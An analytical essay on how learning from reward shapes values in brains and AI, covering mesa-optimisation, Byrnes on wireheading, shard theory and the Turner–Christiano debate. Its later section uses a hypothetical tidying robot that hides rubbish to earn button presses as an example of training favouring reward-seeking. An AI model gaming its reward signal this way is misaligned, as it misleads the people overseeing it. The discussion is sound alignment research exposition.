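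Our ancestors had no electrodes and few powerful drugs, so selection had little opportunity to remove a tendency to choose the reward signal over everything else, but it also had no need to create one. The existence of reward circuitry is therefore weak evidence that people want to maximise reward. A mismatch between someone's values and their reward circuitry also doesn't necessarily reduce their reproductive success. For example, a parent who puts down photographs to pick up the baby may get less of the reward signal but leave more descendants.

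## How a learner trained by reward comes to want other things, 2019 to 2021

A parent who puts down the photographs and picks up the baby seems to want something other than the reward signal. Such parents are compatible with natural selection, but that doesn't explain how a brain that learns from reward could come to want anything else. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers worried about the aims of future AI systems developed an explanation, first for trained programs in general and then for the brain.

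### Planners that come out of training

In machine learning, programmers choose a criterion, such as points in a game, and a training process adjusts the program until it scores well. The resulting program may just be a large set of fixed responses. But Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that training might also produce a program that plans, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best meets its own objective. They call this "mesa-optimisation", or learned optimisation. Training selects a program for its behaviour, so the program's objective can differ from the programmers' criterion.

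In their evolutionary analogy, plants respond in ways that natural selection has tuned in advance, while people also make plans, some with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers.

Hubinger and colleagues use a rough model to explain why training would produce a planner at all. Suppose that training has a fixed budget P, and that the world contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Building a planner of ability x uses up f(x) of the budget, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. The planner, however, can apply its full ability to whatever situation it is in. The effort available for each situation is then:

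(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

For example, let the budget be 1,000 and let a planner of ability 10 cost 400.

| Kinds of situation | Fixed responses only | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

The planner is worth having only in a varied world. This is a toy model, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it fits the difference between plants and animals.

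The model doesn't specify what the planner will want. Suppose a program gets reward whenever a lamp is on, and the only way to light the lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. The program will behave the same way whether it wants to press the button, light the lamp or get the reward itself, so training can't favour one of these wants over the others. People are in a similar position with pizza, which normally comes with the reward signal.

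Some objectives are also easier to pursue than others. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, and disliking pain is much simpler. Early humans also could not have discovered DNA through their senses, so a desire to spread it would have needed an innate idea of it.

This explains well why people don't aim at genetic fitness, but it works less well for reward. People can't sense their genes, but they can often tell when they feel good, and "do what feels good" is a simple objective. Something else must explain why people don't all adopt it.

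*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019), an essay by one of Hubinger's co-authors, argues more directly that the reward function can't be the objective of a program trained by standard reinforcement learning. "Utility" here loosely means the goal a system pursues. The program chooses each action without consulting the reward, which is used only to adjust the program between actions, and Mikulik reasons that nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to.

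That conclusion is too strong. A person can pursue the welfare of a friend abroad without direct access to it, because they have an idea of the friend and of what would help. A program could likewise form an idea of its reward and pursue the reward. Mikulik allows that a program might learn an accurate representation of the reward. His argument still shows that training by reward doesn't automatically make reward the goal. Turner developed this point in 2022 by looking at what reinforcement strengthens.

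### What the planner can't find out in advance

Steven Byrnes applied these ideas to learning within a single lifetime. In *Inner alignment in the brain* (Byrnes, 2020), he crudely divided the brain into a neocortex that learns and plans, and older structures beneath it that calculate rewards to direct it. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk, *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, calls these parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem.

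Byrnes's fullest account from this period is *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the essay in which a demon edits DEDRA's desires. Byrnes assumes the ability to plan is built in and asks what the planner comes to want, whereas Hubinger and colleagues were interested in planners that training might or might not produce. Suppose someone is deciding whether to watch a film a second time.

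1. The planner imagines the evening, using the person's model of the world.
2. The value function rates the imagined evening at, say, 2 points, based on what the person has learned about films.
3. No other plan gets a higher rating, so the person watches the film.
4. The film is even better the second time, and the reward circuitry delivers 5 points.
5. The updating process (the demon) finds an error of 5 − 2 = 3 and raises the value of whatever the person was thinking about, perhaps the film or its director.

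The actual reward arrives only at step 4, after the person has made the decision. A chess program can check an imagined position against the rules to see whether it is a win, but a person can't run their reward function on an imagined evening. They have to estimate the reward from past experience, and they find out the actual reward only by watching the film.

The rats that suddenly wanted salt complicate this picture, because an innate mechanism seems to have responded to the thought of salt before they tasted any. Byrnes therefore adds another layer, in which learned predictors estimate what a plan will lead to, such as a lot of food or a salty taste, and innate circuits combine these estimates with the state of the body. If someone low on salt thinks of eating a salty cracker, the thought can trigger some reward. But the prediction that the cracker will be salty is still learned and may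 be wrong, so the planner has no access to the true score.

The value function also evaluates different things from the reward function. *My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021; AGI is artificial general intelligence) gives the example of the idea that the universe is infinite. A person can like or dislike this idea, but we wouldn't expect innate circuitry to score it. Conversely, a pattern of sights and sounds that nobody has thought of might be very rewarding, but nobody can want it or plan to bring it about until they have some idea of it.

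So the planner wants things in its model of the world. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) had similarly proposed that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received reward, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. Sotala thought that pleasant and unpleasant feelings attached to a concept might partly encode its value. These feelings can spread, much as value spread from the cheese to the sound and then to the light. Someone who avoids the zoo for fear of seeing snakes may become anxious about any situation in which they might be invited there.

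Over time, the updating process pulls the planner's ratings towards the rewards that actually follow, but it can go wrong. In an example from *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Tessa punches you in the stomach and you mistake her for her identical twin, Jessa. You would then be nervous around Jessa.

Even without mistakes, the same rewards can fit several different values. A child who is told off every time a parent catches them lying might come to dislike lying, or only to dislike getting caught. Byrnes points out that "I like it when there's a reward signal" fits every possible history of rewards, so experience can never rule it out. If people mostly want other things, it must be because of how the brain assigns credit.

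### Why the signal might get little credit

When an unexpected reward arrives, a person may be thinking about several things, such as the food, the friend across the table and perhaps how good this feels. If each gets some credit, the person will come to want all of them somewhat. This would give them what Byrnes calls a *weak wireheading drive*, a weak desire for reward that he attributes to nearly everyone. They would have a *strong wireheading drive* only if the other things ended up with no value of their own. Byrnes suggests three factors that affect how much credit the reward signal gets.

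Timing is one reason a learner trained by reward may come to want other things. If credit goes mainly to thoughts just before the prediction error, thoughts about the reward signal are unlikely to get much, because a person notices the signal only once it has arrived. The thought "I'm about to eat candy" comes early enough to get credit. However, people can also look forward to feeling good, and that thought comes early enough too.

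Another factor is which explanation the person learned first. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" and relates it to blocking, the effect in which a rat that already expects sugar after a sound learns little about a lamp that comes on with it. Suppose that the expected reward is the sum of the values of the concepts a person has in mind:

error = reward − (value of "candy" + value of "signal in my brain")

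A child learns that candy brings a reward of 1, so "candy" gets a value of 1. Years later, the same person reads about neuroscience and learns that eating candy sets off a certain signal in the brain. They now have both concepts in mind when they eat candy, and "signal in my brain" starts with a value of 0. The error is the reward minus the combined value of the two concepts, or 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the new concept gains no value, however much candy the person eats. If both concepts had been in mind from the start and had learned at the same rate, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5.

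This protection holds only as long as "candy" predicts the reward correctly:

| What happens | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candy brings its usual reward of 1 | 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 | No change |
| Candy comes with an unusually strong signal of 3 | 3 − (1 + 0) = 2 | Both concepts gain value |
| A drug triggers a signal of 1 without candy | 1 − 0 = 1 | "Signal in my brain" gains value |
| The person eats candy when full and gets no reward | 0 − 1 = −1 | "Candy" loses value |

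In the second case, repeated experience would raise "candy" to 2 and "signal in my brain" to 1, which together predict the 3. Something similar happened when Steinberg and colleagues made rats' dopamine cells fire as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats learned about the lamp after all.

The last case is a more serious problem for Byrnes's argument because it happens to everyone. Suppose candy is rewarding only half the time. "Candy" loses value when it isn't rewarding, so when it is, the reward is larger than expected and "signal in my brain" can gain value. If the person thinks about the signal every time it occurs, this simple learner will eventually give "signal in my brain" a value of 1 and "candy" a value of 0, because the signal occurs exactly when the reward does.

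Two things protect real people from this. They can learn a more precise concept, such as "candy when I'm hungry", which predicts the reward nearly as well, and they rarely think about the signal at the right moment, so timing matters here too. "Finders Keepers" is therefore weaker on its own than it first appears. Experiments on blocking support the general principle, but Byrnes offers no experiment on whether it applies to people's thoughts about their own brains.

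The remaining factor is a possible bias towards simple predictors based on the senses. Byrnes thinks the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, can use only fairly simple information from the senses, while parts of the prefrontal cortex can use abstract knowledge. A sweet taste would then get credit more easily than an idea from neuroscience. He says he is still confused about how this works. This factor is the least convincing of the three, because the feeling of pleasure isn't an abstract idea, and some people care a great deal about abstract ideas such as justice and science.

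Together, the three factors make it plausible that most people want to feel good but also want many other things. They also suggest that the desire for the reward signal should grow with direct experience of it. *Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses an AI that receives reward when someone presses a button. Telling the AI about the button would not be enough to make it want the button pressed, but a few direct "hits" of reward could be, just as people become addicted to drugs by trying them, not by hearing about them. Even then, the credit may go to the button or the syringe, since it comes before the signal. Someone severely addicted to heroin could therefore want heroin without wanting the reward signal itself.

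### Refusing the first dose

Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) treats this as one of the clearest examples of values that have diverged from reward. The reward function would score taking the drug highly, but the value function rates it as bad, and the person acts on the value function.

Suppose someone who has never tried heroin rates the plan of taking it at −5, because it reminds them of a friend who lost his job and family. Taking it would bring an immediate reward of 10. The error would be 10 − (−5) = 15, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the new rating would be −5 + 7.5 = 2.5. In this simple learner, one dose would make the plan attractive. But the reward can raise the rating only after the person takes the drug, and the low rating stops them from taking it.

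A defender of reward maximisation can reasonably reply that the value function is supposed to estimate all the reward that follows, not only the reward on the first evening. If the drug brings 10 points today and then takes away 1 point a day for 30 days, the total is −20, and a rating of −5 is too favourable if anything. Someone who refuses the drug is doing what a far-sighted reward maximiser would do, which is how Ainslie would explain it. The example shows a mismatch only if the person would still refuse a drug that brought more reward over their whole life, such as one with a safe and endless supply. Many people probably would refuse it, as they refuse Nozick's machine, but ordinary caution about heroin doesn't prove that they would.

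Some people go further and take medicine that changes how a drug affects them. Naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids, and disulfiram makes people feel ill if they drink alcohol. Byrnes describes these people as essentially editing their own reward function to agree with their value function, the reverse of usual learning, in which the value function changes to fit the reward function.

Unlike someone who has never tried the drug, these people have felt its reward many times, so their learning has had every chance to raise its value. Their decision to take naltrexone must come from other things they value, such as being a reliable parent. These desires can conflict because the updating process changes them piece by piece and doesn't make them consistent. Byrnes likes the idea of eating candy because it is yummy, and also the idea of not eating it because that is healthy. When he isn't hungry,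 the second desire can lead him to throw the candy away so that it isn't there when the first one returns. People do the same when they leave their phone across the room to get some work done. Shard theory, proposed in 2022, explains human values in terms of such competing motives.

Someone might take naltrexone because they expect sobriety to be more rewarding in the long run, so better evidence comes from how people feel about changes to their own desires. Byrnes prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if the older parts of his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Someone who wanted only reward would not object to losing that love if something equally rewarding replaced it. Most parents would presumably be horrified, although this is a thought experiment and nobody has observed parents making such a choice.

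A person who refuses to wirehead, even though it would bring them more reward over their whole life, has a value function that predicts reward incorrectly. Under Byrnes's definition, correcting this error would improve their inner alignment, but it would also lead them to wirehead. Byrnes thinks AI designers should try to prevent this particular correction.

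## The 2022 claim that human values are an inner alignment failure

Byrnes worried about a learner whose values come to match its reward function too well. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, went further and argued that human values exist because they became misaligned with the brain's reward circuitry, and that AI researchers should work out how to cause something similar on purpose. With Alex Turner, who proposed the pizza test, he then developed an account of how values form, called *shard theory*. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes it as focusing on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

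### Failing on purpose

Pope's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human values come from an inner alignment failure.
2. Humans are the only systems that have human values.
3. So inner alignment failure is the only process known to have produced human values.

To support the first premise, Pope pointed out that people don't try to maximise their genetic fitness and don't wirehead. AI researchers usually treat inner alignment failure as a danger. Pope took the danger seriously, but thought they should also ask how to induce a failure that is likely to give an AI human-compatible values.

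The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is less informative than it sounds, because many different processes could produce an inner alignment failure. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould contaminated one of his dishes, but contaminating more dishes would have been a poor way to make more of it. Pope's advice is useful only with an account of how this particular failure led to human values.

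The first premise also needs more support. Most people have never had the chance to wirehead. The woman with the thalamic electrode came close, and she gave up nearly everything else for the stimulation.

### Circuits that bring about their own use

Pope's account starts from the fact that the brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use. A circuit therefore tends to last longer if it leads a person to act in ways that keep it in use.

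Suppose a circuit loses 10% of its strength each week it goes unused. One circuit recognises dogs when they happen to appear, which is one week in four. Another also inclines the person to walk through the park, where there are dogs, so it is active three weeks in four. After 20 weeks, the first circuit has gone unused for 15 weeks and retains 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of its strength. The second has gone unused for only 5 weeks and retains 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

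Over many years, most of the surviving circuits would be ones that tend to bring about their own use. Pope describes them as wanting to survive, but the process doesn't require any wants, just as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to. He thinks the circuits behind our values also tend to bring about their own use. These circuits often favour different actions, and a person's overall values are something like a compromise between them.

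Pope used this idea to explain why people are wary of wireheading, which means directly stimulating the brain's reward circuitry. On his account, our values are strategies that have brought reward in particular situations. If wireheading brought far more reward than any of them, the brain would stop using the circuits behind those values and prune them. Circuits that steer a person away from wireheading therefore last longer.

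Pruning doesn't fully explain why people would refuse to wirehead. It removes circuits that have fallen out of use, and hardly anyone has had the chance to wirehead, so it can't have selected for refusing it in particular. Pruning might have produced a general wariness of anything that crowds out ordinary life. If it didn't, people have to foresee what wireheading would do to the things they care about, in which case their foresight explains the refusal and pruning adds little to the explanation.

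A commenter proposed a simpler reason to refuse wireheading, that it leaves a person vulnerable and so may bring less pleasure in the end. Someone replied with a case in which an AI does the wireheading and guarantees an enormous amount of future pleasure. That still didn't seem good to them, and judging by people's answers to Nozick's experience machine, many would agree.

Pope's account of our love of variety is more original. He argues that a person has circuits for recognising and thinking about dogs only because there are dogs in their life. A future without dogs would leave those circuits unused, so they would steer the person away from it, even if something supposedly better replaced the dogs. He thinks this is also why people want to see sunsets, not just know that they exist. His account also predicts some hesitation about a future with no pain or war, because people have circuits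 for thinking about those too, though other values can outweigh it.

Pope expects the reluctance to lose something to grow with its complexity and with how often we deal with it. This makes the idea testable in principle, but the prediction looks doubtful. Commuters deal with traffic jams every day and would presumably be glad to be rid of them. Pope could say that their other values outweigh the attachment, but if he can always say this, the prediction rules out very little. Two simpler explanations for the love of variety are curiosity and that children learn early that having several kinds of food and tools is useful.

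The account also covers how people gain new values. Someone who takes up gardening forms new circuits for thinking about plants, which influence what they want. An agent trying to maximise one fixed quantity would not normally acquire new aims this way. According to Pope, each value applies mainly to certain decisions, and the more decisions a person's existing values cover, the less room there is for new ones. This would explain why childhood shapes our values so much and why they change less as we age.

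One of his examples is someone who learned as a child not to steal and later encounters utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Utilitarianism might permit robbing a bank to help the poor, so the person could reject it, use it only for questions such as which charity to support, or adopt a version that tells people to follow useful rules, including a rule against theft. The older value survives in all three cases. People do argue about ethics in much this way, but that may just be because they are more confident that stealing is wrong than that utilitarianism is right.

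Pope called his account a simplification. Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, and a slightly different group responds each time, so the brain doesn't contain a fixed set of separate circuits that could bargain. This makes it hard to say exactly what is supposed to survive pruning.

### After a friend smiles

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner published in September 2022, keeps the bargaining and relies much less on pruning. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is strongest in situations like those in which reward built it up. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the research centre where Turner was working, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile:

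1. Someone decides to spend time with a friend and tells a joke.
2. The friend smiles, and seeing the smile triggers the reward signal.
3. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet and the idea of telling a joke.
4. These strengthened thoughts form a "friendship-shard".
5. When the friend is nearby again, the shard inclines the person to spend time with them.

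The theory builds on Turner's view that genes leave the fine wiring of the cortex mostly to chance. It also assumes that the brain learns both by reward and by predicting what will happen next. Pope and Turner suggest that step 2 might need only a crude innate detector for smiles. The concept of a friend comes from learning to predict the world.

Prediction also turns simple habits into plans. In Pope and Turner's main example, the taste of sugar rewards a baby, who learns to grab a juice pouch when it is in front of her. One day the pouch is behind her, and she happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. The reward makes her more likely to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her. Later she can imagine where the juice might be and plan how to get it.

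Pope and Turner describe shards as making bids for and against plans. They don't give numbers, but suppose that someone's friendship shard competes with a desire to rest:

| Situation | Bid for an evening with the friend | Bid for resting at home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is in the room and suggests going out | 6 | 4 | Go out |
| The friend suggests it by text message | 3 | 4 | Stay at home |

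Turner says that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them, which he attributes to past rewards that came mostly in their company. Someone who relied on a single accurate estimate of how rewarding an evening with friends would be would make the same choice whether or not the friends were there. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* suggests that negotiation between shards could also explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement.

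The theory similarly explains an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. If people were rewarded for helping children mostly face to face, the shard would be much stronger near a drowning child than in front of a charity's website. This is plausible, but other explanations fit just as well. For example, people may feel more responsible when nobody else can help.

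Shard theory better explains why people refuse to wirehead. The friendship shard grew from thoughts about the friend, and the person was rarely thinking about their reward circuitry at the time. When they imagine a life of direct stimulation, they predict seeing much less of the friend, so the shard bids against it. This explanation requires only that the person can foresee the consequences. But someone who often thinks about how good they feel could also develop a shard for feeling good, which would bid for direct stimulation. Shard theory is therefore compatible with the weak wireheading drive that Byrnes attributes to nearly everyone.

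The idea of bidding has some support from biology. A commenter compared it with Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, in *The Hungry Brain*. Different regions of the lamprey's brain specialise in actions such as fleeing or tracking prey, and each sends a signal to the striatum. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that hold back all of these actions by default. It selects the action with the strongest signal, and the basal ganglia then release it. This shows that a brain can choose between actions by competition, but the lamprey's competing actions could be innate, whereas shards are learned.

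### Firing a second bullet

The failure in Pope's first premise could be a mismatch between human values and either natural selection or the brain's reward circuitry. Pope said that human values are misaligned with both.

Turner thinks we can learn much more about AI from the mismatch between people's values and their reward circuitry than from human evolution. The mismatch has arisen separately in billions of people with different genes, cultures and experiences, whereas humans evolved only once. Learning within a lifetime is also more like AI training, because both make many small changes to a single network in response to rewards and failed predictions. Turner accepts that brains differ from AI systems, but argues that evolution differs from AI training in nearly all the same ways, and by more.

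He is probably right about which comparison is closer. But nearly all people have similar reward circuitry and grow up among other humans, so billions of them don't amount to billions of independent experiments. We can learn from them what happens when experiences vary, but much less about what happens when the reward function varies. A commenter on the shard theory essay pointed out that sociopaths live in the same societies as everyone else but don't develop the same concern for others, and suspected that innate rewards make a large difference.

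Another commenter objected to inferring a second success from the first. A gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, but we shouldn't expect the second to land where the first did. Nothing was aiming at human values, so another inner alignment failure would probably produce different ones. Even a close repetition of human history might produce creatures that care about one another and not about us.

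Turner agreed that most bullets fired by evolution would miss. He replied that Pope wanted to understand how reward leads to values within one lifetime and then recreate the parts of that process that matter, rather than run evolution again and hope for a good result.

Turner also thinks the target may be fairly large. He imagines a version of you who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. He expects the two of you would get along and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with rabbits and another with spiders. This example is too easy, since the swap leaves every reward that involves other people unchanged. If the rewards for a friend's smile and a friend's screams were swapped instead, the two of you might not get along at all.

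The commenter worried that many sets of values could be equally successful in evolution and still lead to worlds that people with other values would find worthless. Small differences in values could also grow, because people reshape the environment in which the next generation learns. The commenter suggested simulating evolution twice and asking how much the creatures from the first run would approve of the world made by those from the second, but doubted that such a simple model would be informative.

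The objection defeats any argument that inner alignment failure is promising just because it worked once. It is weaker against Turner's version, because human upbringing has repeatedly produced people with some concern for others. But to reproduce that result in AI, designers would need to know which features of human rewards and upbringing produced this concern, and Pope doesn't identify them in this argument.

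### Misaligned with what?

A commenter posting in the thread as JC objected to calling human values misaligned with reward circuitry at all. JC argued that evolution only favoured reward signals that worked in practice and that nothing was aiming at maximum reward, so people haven't failed at anything by not maximising it.

JC set two requirements for inner misalignment. First, there must be some learning conditions under which we must expect the system to end up maximising a certain quantity. Second, the system must have learned to pursue something else, so that it stops maximising that quantity when conditions change. According to JC, people don't meet the first requirement, because they never try enough possible actions for learning to lead them to maximum reward, and there was no evolutionary pressure for them to do so.

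Turner replied that reward circuitry still grades behaviour and reinforces some of it, which is enough of a standard for human values to be misaligned with. He argued that the grade doesn't have to be a single number, because otherwise AI designers could eliminate inner misalignment by using several numbers, which is absurd. He added that artificial learners don't reliably maximise their reward either, except under ideal conditions.

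He also gave the example of a circuit that delivers reward when a hungry person tastes sugar. The person could learn to like lollipops, chocolate or electrical stimulation of their taste buds, depending on what they had encountered. Turner concluded that the objective built into the circuit is its own greatest possible activation, rather than any of these in particular. JC thought that the objective was whatever behaviour the system tends to produce.

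Both definitions make the question too easy to answer. Under JC's definition, a person could hardly ever be misaligned, just as the bottle cap could only get a perfect score. Nearly everyone is misaligned under Turner's, including someone who stops eating sweets to talk to a friend when more sugar would have been more rewarding. It would be more useful to know how much reward people knowingly give up, and what they give it up for.

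Most of this dispute is therefore about wording. JC and Turner agree that reward circuitry shapes what people want, that people don't maximise the reward signal, and that evolution didn't need them to. JC thought the choice of words probably mattered little to Pope's broader argument, and that seems right. Pope could say that learning by reward gave people goals other than reward, and ask how to give an AI good goals in a similar way. The argument would sound less paradoxical but make the same practical suggestion.

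The remaining factual disagreement is whether people would come to pursue the reward signal if they had enough experience of getting it directly. If so, their present values reflect unfinished learning. Otherwise, the difference between values and reward is a stable feature of how people learn.

### What would count against the theory?

When a reader asked for predictions that could prove shard theory wrong, the reply was that the best approach is to test its assumptions. Evidence that the brain doesn't learn by reward, or that most human motives come from specialised innate mechanisms, would seriously weaken the theory. The theory predicts little about which values a person will have, because these depend on that person's whole history of rewards.

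Pope and Turner gave timidity around sunflowers as an example of something the theory rules out, because they could think of no past rewards that would produce it. But a commenter easily invented a possible history, in which sunflowers become a symbol of nature and people associate nature with timidity. A theory gains little support from explaining the values people have if it can explain almost any value after the fact.

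Some observations count against a version in which all values come from rewards and prediction. The rats that suddenly wanted salt had never found it rewarding. In some animals, hormonal changes around birth lead first-time mothers to care for their young immediately. A reply defending shard theory conceded that innate mechanisms predict both cases better. Turner and Pope's side offered only a speculative explanation of romantic jealousy, involving imitation and past experiences of being left alone.

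The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised the theory in 2022 for underestimating the influence of genes. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences between people. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%.

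Pope replied that he had expected a figure of about 50%. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, which they can do by making different things rewarding to different people. For example, someone who inherits an unusually strong reward response to company might learn to value friendship more. Miller had also argued that, if shard theory were right, the influence of genes should shrink after birth, whereas it tends to grow. Pope answered that the reward system keeps shaping behaviour throughout life.

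These are good replies, and high heritability alone doesn't refute the theory. The theory has more trouble with another of Miller's findings, that growing up in the same family usually has little effect on how similar people's values are once shared genes are taken into account. If childhood rewards shape our values so strongly, we might expect siblings to resemble each other more. Pope could answer that siblings have different friends and experiences, but the theory doesn't predict which of these differences should matter.

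Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote in December 2022 that shard theory had no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a brain or a program. Another reviewer thought that most of the theory's true claims had appeared in earlier research.

*Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compared shard theory with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, such as learning that a sound predicts food. But it leaves out top-down influences, which may make learning less tied to the situation where the reward occurred. For example, someone who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong may lose interest in dozens of dishes at once, without having had a bad experience with any of them.

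People also learn values by copying others. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, proposes that when a society's structure changes, learning from rewards pushes people towards new values, while imitation helps preserve the old ones. A child might adopt her parents' religion, for example, without first finding it rewarding. The proposal is theoretical, but if it is right, a person's own history of rewards explains only part of what they value.

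Direct tests have been rare. Turner later reported that a program trained to solve mazes had several goals that depended on the situation, which supports the idea of shards in artificial networks. He also wrote that he burned out before getting past the basics of the theory and turned to experiments instead. Nobody appears to have tested whether the circuits behind people's values persist by bringing about their own use.

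The claim about context would be easier to test. Experimenters could reward one group for helping a stranger face to face and another for helping by text message, then tell both groups that helping will earn the same reward in either setting. Shard theory predicts that each group will keep helping more in the setting where it learned to help. People who chose the option with the most expected reward would help equally in both.

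## Is reward what a trained mind aims at? The dispute of 2022 to 2024

Shard theory depends on the idea that reward mostly builds up motives other than a desire for reward. Turner defended that idea in *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022, two months before the theory appeared. The essay is mainly about AI systems, but it begins with a person eating pizza, and its critics argued about people as much as about AI.

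### What reward strengthens

In the pizza example, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and most of those are about friends, the pizza shop and the slice. Turner thinks the word "reward" hides this, because it suggests something any agent would want. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it learns that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again, and Turner asks why the robot would want that.

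The robot might have been thinking about reward from the start, in which case training would have strengthened those thoughts too. Turner replies that a robot trained in a blue room might equally have been thinking about blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up caring about those. The comparison is weak because some training in a green room would separate blue walls from reward, while no change of room can separate reward from itself. Still, Turner is right that reward doesn't automatically become a goal.

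He thinks most people value pleasure weakly and some value the reward signal strongly, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that a trained agent could want reward for its own sake. He expects capable AI systems to weakly want reward too. He also accepts that a robot that hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

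In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. A policy-gradient method adjusts a program so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. "Model-free" means that the program has no built-in component for predicting what its actions will lead to. People do make such predictions, so the essay's argument no longer covers the person buying pizza. The claim that people don't aim at reward therefore needs other support, such as Byrnes's reasons for thinking that the reward signal gets little credit in a brain that plans.

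Turner has also described questioning Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk in which Bengio predicted that trained systems would maximise reward. A reader suspected a misunderstanding, because Bengio may have meant only that training searches for a program that gets a lot of reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting program tries to get reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that the program would try to get it.

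### A drug on the other side of the world

Some mathematical results seem to contradict Turner. *Convergence theorems* give conditions under which a learning method is certain to arrive at the behaviour that brings the most reward. One such method, *value iteration*, keeps a table with the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each entry from the situations that can follow it:

V(situation) = the highest available value of r + γ × V(next situation)

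Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Turner's example is an extremely rewarding drug available only on the other side of the world. Suppose γ is 0.9, each day at home brings a reward of 1, and the drug brings a single reward of 100. To get it, the agent has to go from home to the airport and then to a distant city. All values start at 0.

| Update | Value of the city | Value of the airport | Value of home | Best action at home |
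|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 | Stay |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 1.9 | Stay |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 81 | Leave for the airport |

Staying at home forever is worth only 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...). Once the value of the drug has spread back to the agent's home, the agent sets off to get it. Turner says that if people learned like this, their learning algorithm could force them to become drug addicts.

People don't meet the conditions of the theorems. Value iteration starts with a complete description of the world, including the reward for taking the drug. A learner without one has to discover rewards by trying things, and the theorems then apply only if it keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that an agent that tried everything even once would soon kill itself. In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes gave the example of dropping an anvil on your own head.

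So no theorem implies that a person must end up taking a drug they have never tried, though they might hear how good it is and travel to get it. The theorems are more relevant to ordinary pleasures. People try many kinds of food and company over the years, so their habits could come fairly close to the most rewarding ones available, even if they would never consider having an electrode put in their brain.

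### Would training favour a mind that aims at reward?

Christiano objected mainly to Turner's account of what training strengthens. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Training favours whatever earns more reward, so he expects that over time it will favour aiming at reward.

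Suppose the tidying robot trains in 100 rooms. In 95 of them, it earns a button press only by putting the rubbish in the bin. The other 5 have no bin, and the person presses the button if the rubbish is out of sight. A robot that wants rubbish in bins earns 95 presses, while a robot that wants presses also hides the rubbish in the 5 rooms without a bin and earns 100.

Turner had anticipated this kind of argument in the essay. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly don't aim at it, so selecting for something doesn't always produce a mind that wants it. He added that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever reliably comes with it, such as rubbish ending up in bins.

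Christiano replied that this second point requires reward and the task to match perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. He is right that they rarely do, and in the example the 5 odd rooms are enough to give the reward-seeking robot an advantage. Turner's evolutionary example shows that we can't always infer a mind's motives from what it was selected for. But the example is weaker evidence about a learner that understands its training, because early humans didn't know about genes.

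Byrnes suggested how a desire to complete the task could survive an imperfect match. A robot may already want rubbish in bins before it sees any of the odd rooms. If it can foresee how those rooms would change its motives, it may avoid them, as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. People can protect their motives this way because they largely choose their own experiences, but a robot can't if its trainers decide which rooms it enters.

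Christiano also doubted that we can learn much from people about what reward produces. He thinks that human brains do a lot besides learning from reward, and that people's fear of death and desire for their children's success don't look like products of reward alone. Those other processes might then be why people want things other than reward. Byrnes replied that a typical planning program also contains a lot besides reward learning, such as a model of the world that learns by prediction, and people still call it a reinforcement learner. But Christiano's doubt is about using people to predict AI. A parent who cares about a child because of an innate mechanism unrelated to reward still isn't maximising reward.

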